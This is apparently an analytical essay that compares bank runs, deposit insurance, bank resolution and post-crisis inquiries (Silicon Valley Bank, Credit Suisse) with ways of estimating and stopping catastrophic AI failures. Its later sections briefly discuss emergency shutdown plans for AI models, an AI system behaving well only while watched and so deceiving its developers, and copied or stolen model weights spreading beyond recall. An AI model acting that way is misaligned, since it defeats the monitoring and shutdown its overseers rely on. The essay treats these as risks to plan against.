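A bank has hundreds of borrowers, so a single year can give it a useful bound on their default rate. For a terminal failure there is only one world to observe, so each year adds one observation. After five years without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its annual probability is 45%. After 30 such years it is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. Bringing it down to 0.1%, the annual chance of failure that Basel II accepts for a single bank, would take roughly 3,000 years without a failure.

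These figures show only how little a short record can rule out. They don't estimate the risk itself, since we would also see 30 clean years if the risk were zero. They also assume that the risk is the same every year, which is hard to believe of AI because its capabilities change so fast. Updating from prior beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because people who reason correctly from the same record can still reach different answers if they started with different beliefs. Someone who starts out thinking that every annual risk from 0% to 100% is equally likely will expect an annual risk of about 3% after 30 clean years, while someone who was nearly certain that the risk is one in a million will hardly change their mind.

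### Only survivors can consult the record

A further problem may be that any record of past catastrophes, like the database of banking crises, can only contain those that somebody survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on the historical record therefore systematically underestimate the risk of events such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

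The main example from Ćirković and colleagues can be retold with 2,000 planets that have intelligent life, each with a 50% chance of a giant eruption over a million years. An eruption leaves survivors 10% of the time. On average, 1,000 planets have no eruption, and 100 of the 1,000 that do still have inhabitants afterwards. Of the 1,100 inhabited planets, 100 have an eruption in their past, so estimating the risk from their histories gives about 9%. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. This factor is larger for deadlier events, and for events that nobody survives, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history.

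Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He points out that our survival is evidence that giant eruptions are rare, because if they were common, we probably wouldn't have lasted this long. He argues that Ćirković and colleagues correct for the missing catastrophes without taking this evidence into account, and that the two effects cancel out.

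Using the same numbers, suppose that a planet's inhabitants look back over 11 periods of a million years and find one eruption. The simple estimate is one in 11 per period, and multiplying by 5.5 would raise it to one in two. If the true chance is one in 11, the probability of exactly one eruption in 11 periods is about 39%. If it is one in two, the probability is about 0.5%. Both probabilities must also be multiplied by the 10% chance of surviving the eruption, but this leaves their ratio unchanged. The record is therefore about 72 times as likely if the true chance is one in 11 as it is if the true chance is one in two.

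Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. She would have been there to notice if life on Earth had died out, so her estimate can't suffer from the supposed bias. But she and the people on Earth know the same facts about the same eruptions, so Thomas thinks they should reach the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a related argument about observers whose blue sky depends on their planet's past. Once they know the historical record, they can't learn anything more about the risk from the colour of the sky.

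Thomas's argument looks right for the simple model, but it relies on a step that he expects to be controversial. Safe planets produce more people over time than dangerous ones, and philosophers disagree about whether someone can learn anything about the danger just from existing, or from finding out who they are. Thomas holds that ordinary reasoning about chances, such as the chances of coin flips, shouldn't depend on settling this disagreement. A reader who treats the existence of observers as given, and so as no evidence about the danger, can still defend some version of the shadow.

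Even then, the effect may be modest. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the risk of extinction from natural causes from the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. It finds that the risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year, because at a higher rate we would have had less than about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. The paper then allows for the possibility that a species needs a long time to become capable of studying its own past. In its simplest model, this raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, because the few species that reached that stage on a very dangerous planet would have done so quickly and would have a short history. Our record of survival loses most of its value as evidence only if reaching that stage takes an almost fixed time, close to 200,000 years,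 which the paper considers implausible. Thomas thinks that even this correction is unnecessary.

The shadow matters most in practice for natural hazards. If it is real, giant eruptions and impacts may be more likely than the geological record suggests, and researchers should put more weight on evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as telescope surveys of asteroids. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, also concludes that a natural catastrophe might be long overdue and that a surprisingly small human action could set it off. If Thomas is right, no such correction is needed, and our long record of survival is as reassuring as it looks.

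The dispute matters much less for AI. On the view of Ćirković and colleagues, years without an AI catastrophe are no evidence about failures that would kill everyone. On Thomas's view they are evidence, but there are so few of them that the upper bound on the risk is still very high. We can't use the 200,000-year record for AI either, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their result to risks that our ancestors also faced.

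### Estimating a risk without a record

Researchers have tried several ways to estimate the likelihood of events that have never happened. Beard, Rowe and Fox surveyed these methods in a chapter first published in 2020 and included in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). They reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to nuclear war, and found no method best for every purpose.

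The simplest way to estimate the risk of an unprecedented event is to break it into steps that have happened before and multiply their probabilities. For a pandemic caused by risky influenza research, the steps might be a laboratory worker becoming infected and the infection then escaping containment. Two teams used this model and reached estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million. The model's structure was fine, but each team had to decide which past accidents were relevant.

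A fault tree is a more detailed version that comes from safety engineering. The analyst starts with the failure and works backwards, marking at each stage whether several things must all go wrong or any one of them is enough. Suppose an AI system attempts something dangerous with a probability of 1%, a human reviewer misses it 10% of the time, and the emergency shutdown fails 10% of the time. If these are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.01%. If the fault that causes the attempt also disables both safeguards, the chance is 1%, a hundred times higher. Standard fault trees handle such shared causes badly. Bayesian networks handle them better because they let the probability of each event depend on others, but somebody has to supply those conditional probabilities, and with little data the result mostly reflects what that person already believed. Both methods can still be useful when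 the final number is unreliable, because drawing the diagram may reveal that everything depends on one safeguard.

Other researchers study extreme outcomes by adapting large scientific models, such as climate models. These models incorporate a great deal of knowledge about how the system works. But their builders usually designed them to describe likely outcomes, so when one simulates a catastrophe, experts can disagree about whether the danger is real or the model is wrong.

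The remaining method is to ask people for their opinions. About 45% of the sources in the review relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Individual experts tend to be overconfident, and people may give a guess too much weight because a famous person made it. Beard, Rowe and Fox note that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, but few people who published estimates mentioned having had any. Averaging many opinions removes errors in different directions but preserves any bias the whole group shares. The chapter recommends wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

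These methods do not need a past catastrophe, but that also makes them hard to check. Forecasters can practise on elections or disease outbreaks and find out within months how good their forecasts were, but they can't do this for a terminal failure. No one would be left to score the forecast if the failure happened. If someone puts the risk at 5% and the world survives, the forecast may have been reasonable or twenty times too high.

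## Deposit insurance and the winding-up of failed banks

Forecasts of a terminal failure are hard to check, while a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money. Deposit insurance counters this by guaranteeing deposits, and if depositors believe the guarantee, the insurer may never have to pay. Resolution deals with the banks that fail anyway, often in a single weekend. Both methods need a payer, buyer or lender that has survived the failure.

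### A run in numbers

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests the $100 in long-term projects. The projects will be worth $150 if the bank holds them to the end, but only $80 if it sells them all today. Depositors can withdraw their $1 at any time, and the bank pays them in the order they arrive. Those who wait share whatever the projects are worth at the end.

Each dollar that the bank pays out early forces it to sell projects that would have been worth about $1.88. The payoff from waiting therefore depends on how many other people withdraw:

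| People who withdraw early | What each person who waits receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.50 |
| 20 | $1.41 |
| 40 | $1.25 |
| 57 | $1.00 |
| 70 | $0.63 |
| 80 or more | Nothing |

The central result of Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model is that the same bank, with the same assets, has one stable outcome in which people wait and another in which they run. A depositor who expects 20 withdrawals should wait, and one who expects 70 should hurry to the bank. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. When all 100 people run, the first 80 get their dollar back and the last 20 get nothing, even though the projects were sound.

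In the full model, some depositors need their money early, and the bank can't tell them apart from those who are only frightened. One remedy Diamond and Dybvig consider is to stop paying after the normal number of withdrawals. If exactly 20 of 100 depositors need cash, the bank can close its counter after the twentieth, and the other 80 have no reason to rush because they know the remaining projects are safe. But if 30 people turn out to need cash that year, ten of them can't withdraw it.

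A guarantee avoids this problem. If the government promises to top up anyone who would otherwise receive less than $1, waiting pays at least as much as withdrawing, however many others withdraw. People without an urgent need therefore leave their money in the bank. The bank keeps most of its projects, and the government pays nothing.

The promise costs the government nothing only if depositors believe the government could keep it. If all 100 depositors ran, it would owe $20. If they thought it could find only $10, the last ten people in the queue would expect to lose everything, and depositors would again have reason to run early. So the guarantor has to look able to pay in full after the bank has failed. This is the survival assumption, and it matters even if the bank never fails, because depositors decide whether to run now based on what they expect would happen if it did.

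A promise can stop a bank run because people's expectations cause the run. Most dangers from AI are different because an unsafe model stays unsafe however confident people are. Competition between developers may be a partial exception. If each company skimps on testing because it expects its rivals to do the same, a believable assurance that the rivals will test properly could lead them all to test more carefully. That assurance would concern how companies act before a failure, whereas deposit insurance promises to pay depositors after one.

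### Who stands behind the American guarantee

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, insures each depositor for up to $250,000 per bank. It pays from a fund that banks finance through premiums. According to the Kansas City Fed, established community banks currently pay a basic rate of 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year, depending on their finances and their supervisors' ratings. At those rates, a bank with $1 billion of deposits and other debt pays roughly $500,000 to $3.2 million a year. Insured depositors have little reason to care whether their bank is safe, and charging risky banks more helps to offset this side effect of the guarantee.

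The FDIC's target for its insurance fund is 2% of all insured deposits, and by law the target cannot be below 1.35%. According to Felton (2025), *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*, the 2% comes from an analysis by FDIC staff of the fund's losses and income from 1950 to 2010. They calculated how large the fund would have had to be before each of two banking crises to stay above zero without the FDIC raising premiums during the crisis. It would have needed about 2% of insured deposits before the crisis that began in 2008, and more than 2.25% before the one in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Felton therefore treats 2% as a minimum.

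As of late 2025, the deposit insurance fund had never reached its target. Its reserve ratio was 1.48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to an FDIC release reproduced by Compliance Alliance. The FDIC derived the target from past crises, so the target also depends heavily on the assumption that the system learns from failure.

The fund's losses vary widely from year to year. Between 2016 and 2022, about three banks failed each year, costing the fund an average of $172 million a year. The five failures of 2023 cost it $18.8 billion, more than a hundred times that average. This last figure, from Felton, excludes a further sum that the FDIC is recovering separately.

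A fund with $1.48 for every $100 of insured deposits could not pay everyone in a general panic. Depositors trust the guarantee because the FDIC can also charge the surviving banks more and borrow from the Treasury. When failures pushed the fund's balance below zero in 2009, the FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance, and insured depositors still got their money. Treasury loans supply cash quickly, but as Felton notes, they do not rebuild the fund. Other banks have to do that over the following years.

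In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut premiums although the fund was still short of its target. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported a cut of two basis points for small banks and one for large ones. FDIC chairman Travis Hill justified the cut by citing progress in restoring the fund since 2020, when it fell below the legal minimum. Running a smaller fund is reasonable only because some banks will survive a disaster and the FDIC can charge them more afterward.

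### Silicon Valley Bank and the bill for its rescue

American deposit insurance gave Silicon Valley Bank little protection against a run, because so few of its deposits were insured. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next morning. The two sums together were about 85% of its deposits. Washington Mutual was a larger bank, but when it failed in 2008, its customers had withdrawn less than $17 billion over ten days. Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies that knew one another, shared investors and could move their money from a phone.

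Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, during business hours. Over the weekend they worried that customers of similar banks might also withdraw their deposits on Monday. Tarullo points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that Silicon Valley Bank was only the 16th largest bank in the country at the end of 2022. Signature, a New York bank that regulators closed that Sunday, was the 29th.

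American law normally requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least, which often leaves uninsured depositors with losses. The law allows an exception for systemic risk if the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommend it and the Treasury Secretary then approves it in consultation with the President. They had completed these steps by the evening of Sunday 12 March, and on Monday every depositor at the two banks had access to their money.

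The promise covered only those two banks. Customers of First Republic, a Californian bank of similar size, could hope for the same treatment but had no guarantee of it. They kept withdrawing their money, and the bank failed on 1 May 2023. A guarantee calms depositors who are sure it covers them, and the authorities had been deliberately vague about who else might be covered.

The law also requires the FDIC to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors through a special assessment, an extra charge on other banks. The FDIC set the charge at 3.36 basis points a quarter for eight quarters, on each banking group's uninsured deposits above $5 billion at the end of 2022. In an FDIC example, a bank with $7.5 billion of uninsured deposits pays the charge on $2.5 billion of them, or $840,000 a quarter. More than a hundred banking groups have paid for mistakes made at another bank, including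 some that competed with it.

The final cost is unknown. The FDIC estimated it at $19.2 billion in March 2024 and $16.7 billion at the end of September 2025, according to its *Special Assessment Collection*. Because the estimate fell, the FDIC reduced the eighth payment, due in March 2026, to avoid collecting too much. The lower estimate still includes $1.71 billion that Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company had on deposit there and wants back.

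On 28 August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the parent's successor could not pursue this claim (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*). The judge found that the bank's executives had been negligent in taking so much interest-rate risk, and held the parent responsible for their decisions. An appeals court also sided with the FDIC on a procedural point in the same dispute (Law360, *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*). If the FDIC ultimately wins and its other estimates hold, the cost will fall to about $15 billion and the banks will get credits against future premiums. The FDIC expects to close the accounts of the two failed banks only "many years in the future".

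The two failures have led to more than three years of asset sales, revised invoices and court hearings, all carried out by institutions that the failures left intact. The weakness behind them also remains. American banks' paper losses on bonds and similar securities rose from $326.7 billion to $486 billion in the third quarter of 2026 as interest rates climbed, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026). That is well below the $684 billion of three years earlier, and the FDIC considers the industry's capital and liquidity strong.

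### Taking over a bank in a weekend

Resolution has to start before a bank runs out of money, because otherwise the first depositors to withdraw would take most of what is left. American regulators normally have to act within 90 days once a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, and can act sooner if it cannot pay depositors. European authorities can step in when a bank is "failing or likely to fail" and no private rescue is expected. Both rules rely on officials noticing the problem and being willing to say so, which takes some courage because declaring that a bank is failing ensures that it fails.

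For a small bank the rest is routine. The FDIC quietly shows the bank's books to possible buyers in advance. Its staff arrive on a Friday as the branches close, take control from the directors and sort out which assets and deposits the buyer will take. By Monday the customers usually belong to another bank. Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank in Philadelphia, which closed in August, was the fifth American bank to fail in 2026. *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues* (Sanneh, 2026) put the expected cost to the fund at $5.5 million. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can run the bank itself temporarily, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank until First Citizens bought most of it two weeks later.

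The largest banks are too big for this, because few buyers could absorb one and a sale would create an even bigger bank. Regulators developed bail-in for these banks. It makes a bank's long-term creditors pay for its recovery. The table shows a bank with $8 billion of capital that loses $12 billion.

| $ billion | Before | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 88 | 88 |
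| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Long-term debt | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Capital | 8 | −4 | 8 |

The authorities first cancel the old owners' shares. They then cancel $4 billion of the long-term debt to cover the shortfall, and turn the remaining $8 billion into new shares. The former creditors now own a bank with as much capital as before, depositors have lost nothing, and nobody has had to put in new money.

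A bail-in only works if the bank has enough long-term debt, whose holders can't demand their money back during a run. International standards therefore require the world's most important banks, about 30 of them, to have capital and long-term debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets. A bail-in repairs the balance sheet but brings in no cash. If depositors are still withdrawing money when the bank reopens on Monday, the central bank has to lend it enough to pay them.

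American regulators can reject a large bank's living will if they find it unrealistic, and restrict the bank until it improves the plan. In December 2016 they stopped Wells Fargo from setting up new foreign banking units for this reason.

In June 2026, the FDIC proposed removing more than half of the required content from insured banks' resolution plans and focusing them on practical information instead of strategies for winding the bank up (Cleary Gottlieb, *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*, 2026). A companion proposal would offer large banks a discount of up to one basis point on their premiums if they prepare for their own failure. They could earn it by showing that the FDIC could quickly access their data and internal systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026).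 The public could comment on both proposals until the end of August, Orrick InfoBytes reported.

There is a good argument for this change, since a bank can't know years ahead how it will fail, and officials will need passwords and customer records whatever the cause. But the longer plans also made banks examine which parts of their business depended on which others, and a bank that never does this may not discover those dependencies until the day it is closed.

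### The plan that Switzerland didn't use

Credit Suisse should have shown that bail-in works, because it was one of the world's most important banks, it had a resolution plan, and its troubles built up slowly. After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew 138 billion francs of deposits in the last quarter of 2022 alone. Withdrawals sped up again in March 2023, as American banks failed and Credit Suisse's largest shareholder refused to invest more. Like Silicon Valley Bank, it lost its customers' trust while it still looked adequately capitalised. Its official capital ratio was about 14%, comfortably above the minimum.

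The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had prepared a bail-in of Credit Suisse that would have wiped out the shareholders, cancelled 16 billion francs of AT1 bonds (high-interest debt that authorities can write off in a crisis) and turned about 57 billion francs of other bonds into shares. On Sunday 19 March the government announced instead that UBS, the other big Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs.

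The Swiss authorities had several reasons for not using a bail-in to rescue Credit Suisse. Nobody had ever tried one on a bank of that size, and they feared that imposing losses on bondholders around the world could spread the panic they were trying to stop. Many of the bonds were in foreign hands, so exchanging them for shares over a weekend raised difficult questions under American securities law. Customers had been leaving for months and might have kept leaving even after the bank was recapitalised. The bank would also have needed enormous loans, and Switzerland had to use emergency powers to put a government guarantee behind some of the central bank's lending.

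Defenders of bail-in can reply that the plan was ready and that the government preferred a sale while it had a buyer. That is probably true, and it weakens the claim that resolution "failed" in 2023. But officials will always compare an untested plan with whatever else is available at the time, and they won't use it if it looks riskier than improvising.

The sale also reversed the normal order of losses. Shareholders are supposed to lose everything before creditors lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs while the AT1 bondholders got nothing. Thousands of bondholders challenged the write-off in court, and in October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled it unlawful. The court found that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, so the bond contracts' conditions for a write-off had not been satisfied, and that the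 emergency decree was not a sufficient legal basis. FINMA and UBS appealed to the country's highest court.

The government's guarantees worked much as Diamond and Dybvig's model would predict. UBS repaid the state-backed loans, and in August 2023 it gave up a guarantee against losses of up to 9 billion francs without claiming any of it.

But Switzerland couldn't rescue UBS the way it rescued Credit Suisse, because UBS's balance sheet is now roughly twice the size of the Swiss economy and there is no larger Swiss bank to buy it. In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital, which the government estimated would require up to $26 billion more. UBS objected that this was excessive, and the change needs an act of parliament.

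### What a takeover needs

The cases of 2023 suggest four conditions for winding up a bank safely. Each has a counterpart for an AI model that has become dangerous.

| Condition | For a bank | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Officials see falling capital or heavy withdrawals before the money is gone | The developer notices dangerous behaviour before the harm is done |
| Control | The law lets officials take over from the owners, including abroad | Someone has the authority to stop the model and can reach every copy |
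| Separable functions | Accounts and payments can move to another bank | Users can switch to another model or manage without one |
| A working system | Buyers, courts and a central bank are still operating | Other providers, power, communications and government are still operating |

A rescue depends on warning, legal control and a sound banking system, but it can succeed despite a weakness in one of these if the others are strong. The FDIC had almost no warning once the run on Silicon Valley Bank had started, but it had clear legal control and a sound banking system to rely on. With Credit Suisse, regulators had months of warning, although control over the bank's foreign bonds was uncertain. Nobody has had to resolve a large bank without a working system around it, and it is hard to see what resolution would mean in that case, since the procedure consists of handing the failed bank's business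 to somebody else.

### Plans for stopping an AI model

In Mehta's mapping of bank rules onto AI, the counterpart of a living will is a plan for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency. The developer would commit to the plan in advance, and writing it would expose hidden dependencies before a crisis. Such dependencies are easy to underestimate. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. That was an ordinary product change, whereas in an emergency the users relying on a model might include hospitals or the developer's own security team.

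An emergency shutdown stops a service while the company continues, so it is only loosely comparable to a living will, which describes how services can continue when the company fails. The bankruptcy of an AI developer is a closer parallel. The developer's most valuable asset might be the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and a bankruptcy court would normally want to sell them for the best price. A living will could specify who guards the weights if the staff stop being paid, which buyers are acceptable and how customers move to another provider. Such a plan assumes that the wider system survives, which is reasonable here because a bankruptcy leaves the rest of the world in place.

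Stopping a model has two advantages over closing a bank. The developer can keep the weights and restart the model later, so a false alarm loses some business, whereas announcing that a healthy bank is failing would destroy it. The developer could also practise by switching the model off for an hour every few months to see what breaks, but no regulator can close a large bank as a drill. Both advantages make it easier to set a sensitive trigger and act on it early. They shrink as people depend more on the model for things that can't wait an hour, and managers facing that disruption might hesitate as the Swiss authorities did.

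A pause commitment works even earlier. It is a developer's promise to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safety measures fall behind. Anthropic included pause commitments in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced them with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Mehta thinks the change strengthens the case for a formal equivalent of the living will.

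That seems right about enforcement. A company can rewrite its own policy, particularly when following it becomes expensive, while a bank can't exempt itself from a living will required by law. A developer could fairly object that if it pauses alone, less careful rivals may overtake it, but that is an argument for a rule that binds them all, which no company can impose by itself. Reports and roadmaps don't oblige anyone to stop, though they may still help outsiders see a danger coming.

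Suppose monitors take six hours to notice that an AI model is misbehaving, managers take another twelve to agree to stop it, and engineers take one more to do so. An emergency shutdown would then come in time if the harm takes more than 19 hours to become irreversible. A faster off switch would save at most one hour, whereas letting the engineer on duty stop the model without asking would save up to twelve. The largest gains may therefore come from deciding beforehand who can act, and on what evidence. Bank regulators face the same problem, since the run on Silicon Valley Bank took only about a day.

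Some failures happen too quickly or are too well hidden for developers to rely on responding to them. An agent may delete records or send out a stolen dataset in seconds, and Nagaraj and Lee prove, within their model, that responding once such an event has begun can fail. An AI system that behaves well whenever it is being watched may never trigger a response. Researchers disagree about how likely future systems are to deceive their developers in this way, but a plan that depends on detecting a problem first can't be the main protection against such deception.

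The other limit is that models can be copied. A developer can shut down a model that runs only in data centres it controls, but it can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen, and a court order would reach only the copies that officials can find. Mehta makes the related point that central banks can flood the financial system with money when safeguards fail, but there is no equivalent backstop once a misaligned system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, has begun to spread.

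## Inquiries after crises and whether their lessons last

After the authorities sell or wind up a failed bank, someone usually investigates why it failed. US law requires some of these investigations. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, for example, had to write the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) because the failure cost the deposit insurance fund a material amount. Such inquiries are the most deliberate attempt to learn from failure. Banking is a good place to test the assumption that the system learns, because failures are frequent, records are thorough and most institutions survive the damage.

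### From a failure to a rule

Turning a failure into a rule takes roughly five steps, and each one needs something that survived.

| Step | What investigators or lawmakers do | What has to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Collect accounts, emails and examiners' files | The files, and somebody with the power to demand them |
| Witnesses | Question managers, staff and officials | People who remember what happened and will talk |
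| Causal account | Work out which decisions mattered | Analysts, and similar firms that did not fail |
| Recommendations | Propose changes | An agency or company able to make them |
| Law | Pass and enforce new rules | A legislature, courts and an industry to regulate |

Federal Reserve staff had all of this when they reviewed their own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. They began on 13 March 2023, three days after the bank closed, and finished on 28 April. The Federal Reserve (2023) published examination records that it normally keeps confidential, so outsiders could check the reasoning. The reviewers knew that the bank's 31 unresolved supervisory findings were a bad sign because similar banks had about a third as many, a comparison that depended on those banks still existing.

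Inquiries can still produce lessons when some losses are irreversible or part of the cause remains unexplained. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) describes an explosion in New Zealand's Pike River coal mine that killed 29 people in 2010. The deaths were irreversible, but investigators could still establish how the company and its inspectors had behaved. After the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, investigators never worked out exactly why the petrol vapour exploded with such force, but they still found many problems to fix. A terminal failure would remove everything in the table's last column at once.

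### Four inquiries and their timing

The steps often happen out of order. In three of these four cases, politicians made the main decision before the investigators had finished.

| Inquiry | Who investigated | The main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pecora hearings, 1933–34 | A US Senate committee | Congress passed new banking and securities laws in 1933, during the hearings |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2009–11 | Ten people chosen by leaders in Congress | Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act six months before the report |
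| Royal Bank of Scotland report, 2011 | The bank's own regulator | The government announced the regulator's abolition 18 months before the report |
| Silicon Valley Bank review, 2023 | The bank's own supervisor | Regulators proposed tougher capital rules three months later but never adopted that version |

The Pecora hearings are the usual model of a successful inquiry. The Senate banking committee had been investigating Wall Street since 1932 with little effect, and in January 1933 it hired Ferdinand Pecora, a New York prosecutor, to lead the questioning. Pecora worked from documents the committee had forced banks to hand over. Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, had to admit selling shares to his wife at a loss to avoid income tax. His bank had also sold the public Peruvian bonds that its own staff considered bad risks. Mitchell resigned within days. Most of the ideas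 for the new laws came from others, though. Senator Carter Glass was already trying to separate deposit-taking from securities dealing before Pecora arrived, and the hearings provoked the public anger he needed.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gathered far more evidence and had less influence. It interviewed more than 700 people, but the main American reform of the period, the Dodd-Frank Act, was already law when the commission reported in January 2011. The commissioners also disagreed about the cause, and their explanations would justify quite different laws. The six appointed by Democrats concluded that the crisis was avoidable, and blamed weak regulation and reckless risk-taking. Three of the four Republican appointees gave more weight to a worldwide credit bubble, because countries with very different regulators had got into similar trouble. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed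 the American government's housing policy.

Congress took a risk by passing Dodd-Frank before the commission reported, but waiting would also have been risky. In November 2010 the Republicans, nearly all of whom had voted against the act, won control of the House of Representatives. If Congress had waited for the commission, the act might never have passed.

The British inquiry concerned Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which the government had rescued in 2008 with about £46 billion. The bank's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), at first published only a short statement that it had closed its investigation. It published a full report a year later, after politicians and the press protested. The FSA blamed the bank's managers, thin capital and heavy short-term borrowing, but also acknowledged its own failings. Black notes from the report that the FSA's board minutes showed very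 little discussion of whether banks were financially sound, and that the FSA had felt unable to interfere much with RBS's business because politicians wanted to protect London's position as a financial centre.

By then the government had decided to abolish the FSA. But the report added to a debate about bankers' personal responsibility, and a 2013 law made senior executives answerable for the parts of a bank they run.

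### Two explanations of Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve's 2023 review gave four reasons for the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's board and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors didn't appreciate how vulnerable it became as it grew. When they did find problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. Looser rules and a gentler approach to supervision from 2018 onwards made all of this worse.

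Supervisors clearly acted slowly. In November 2021 they sent the bank six findings about basic problems in how it managed its cash. They still kept its liquidity rating at satisfactory, partly because they had given it that rating in July and wondered whether it was reasonable to change it so soon. In August 2022 they downgraded the bank for the first time in at least five years. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but the bank failed before they could deliver it.

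The fourth cause is more controversial. The reviewers found no written order to go easy on banks, but staff repeatedly told them about pressure to reduce the burden on firms and to gather more proof before acting. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast. A change in the size thresholds also delayed closer supervision by at least three years. The reviewers calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to report $1.9 billion less capital, either of which would have been an early warning.

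The reviewers were careful about how much this proved. The bank might have kept itself small enough to avoid the earlier rules, and the reviewers admitted that it is hard to divide the blame among several causes from a single event.

In June 2023, Michelle Bowman, who now runs supervision at the Federal Reserve, called for an independent review of that year's bank failures, according to *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* gives the official reasons for hiring a consulting firm, Starling, which were that insiders had written the first review in a hurry and with a limited scope. The criticism is fair, and the first reviewers had themselves warned that longer work might reach different conclusions.

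Starling's independence was in dispute before it reported any findings. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators complained that the firm had close ties to Randal Quarles, the official who designed the looser rules of 2019, and pointed out that Bowman had voted for those rules. A second letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) asked the inspector general whether the new review was a waste of government money. Starling's lead investigator promised "facts, not politics" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

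Bowman announced the first results of Starling's SVB review in September 2026. This instalment mainly assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. Supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, reports that Starling blamed a long-standing culture in which examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Bowman said the 2018 law had not caused the delays. Starling also found no evidence that social media had driven the run, whereas the 2023 reviewers thought social media had fuelled it.

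In a second instalment on 30 November, Starling now credited the supervisors with having done a great deal, none of which solved the problem, and blamed the division of responsibility between the Federal Reserve's board in Washington and its regional banks. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that, of the four people who had held Bowman's job or done its work, three described its powers as those of an executive and one described them as shared across a federation.

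The two reviews agree more than the argument about them suggests. In both accounts, supervisors saw trouble, kept collecting evidence, looked for consensus and were unsure who could decide. The disagreement is about whether the policy changes of 2018 and 2019 made this hesitation worse. Bowman points out that Quarles had left his post by October 2021, before the worst of the bank's problems appeared. But the rules he designed stayed in force, and because they phased in slowly, the bank would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. However, Tarullo notes that the shortcomings in supervising the three large American banks that failed in 2023 continued under appointees of both parties, which fits Starling's view that the problem is older. If supervisors were already hesitant and then came under pressure to be gentler, that would explain all of this evidence.

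The people responsible for American bank supervision still disagree about whether loosening the rules contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure, even though more than three years have passed, the files are intact and most of the witnesses are alive. Starling plans four reports, the last of them in early 2027, with policy recommendations to follow, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026). Without waiting for them, the Federal Reserve has begun reorganising its supervision division and cutting it by about 30%. In one change that does follow from the findings, examiners must now send their leaders a monthly list of cases in which they were unsure whether to act.

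### The same six causes in other industries

Black compared the RBS rescue with four disasters outside banking: the explosions at Pike River and Buncefield, the 2010 blowout of the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, and New Zealand's "leaky buildings", a wave of badly built homes that cost their owners up to NZ$11.3 billion by one estimate. In each case, a regulator was responsible for preventing what happened, and an independent or official inquiry had investigated. Black found six contributing causes, and each case involved some or all of them.

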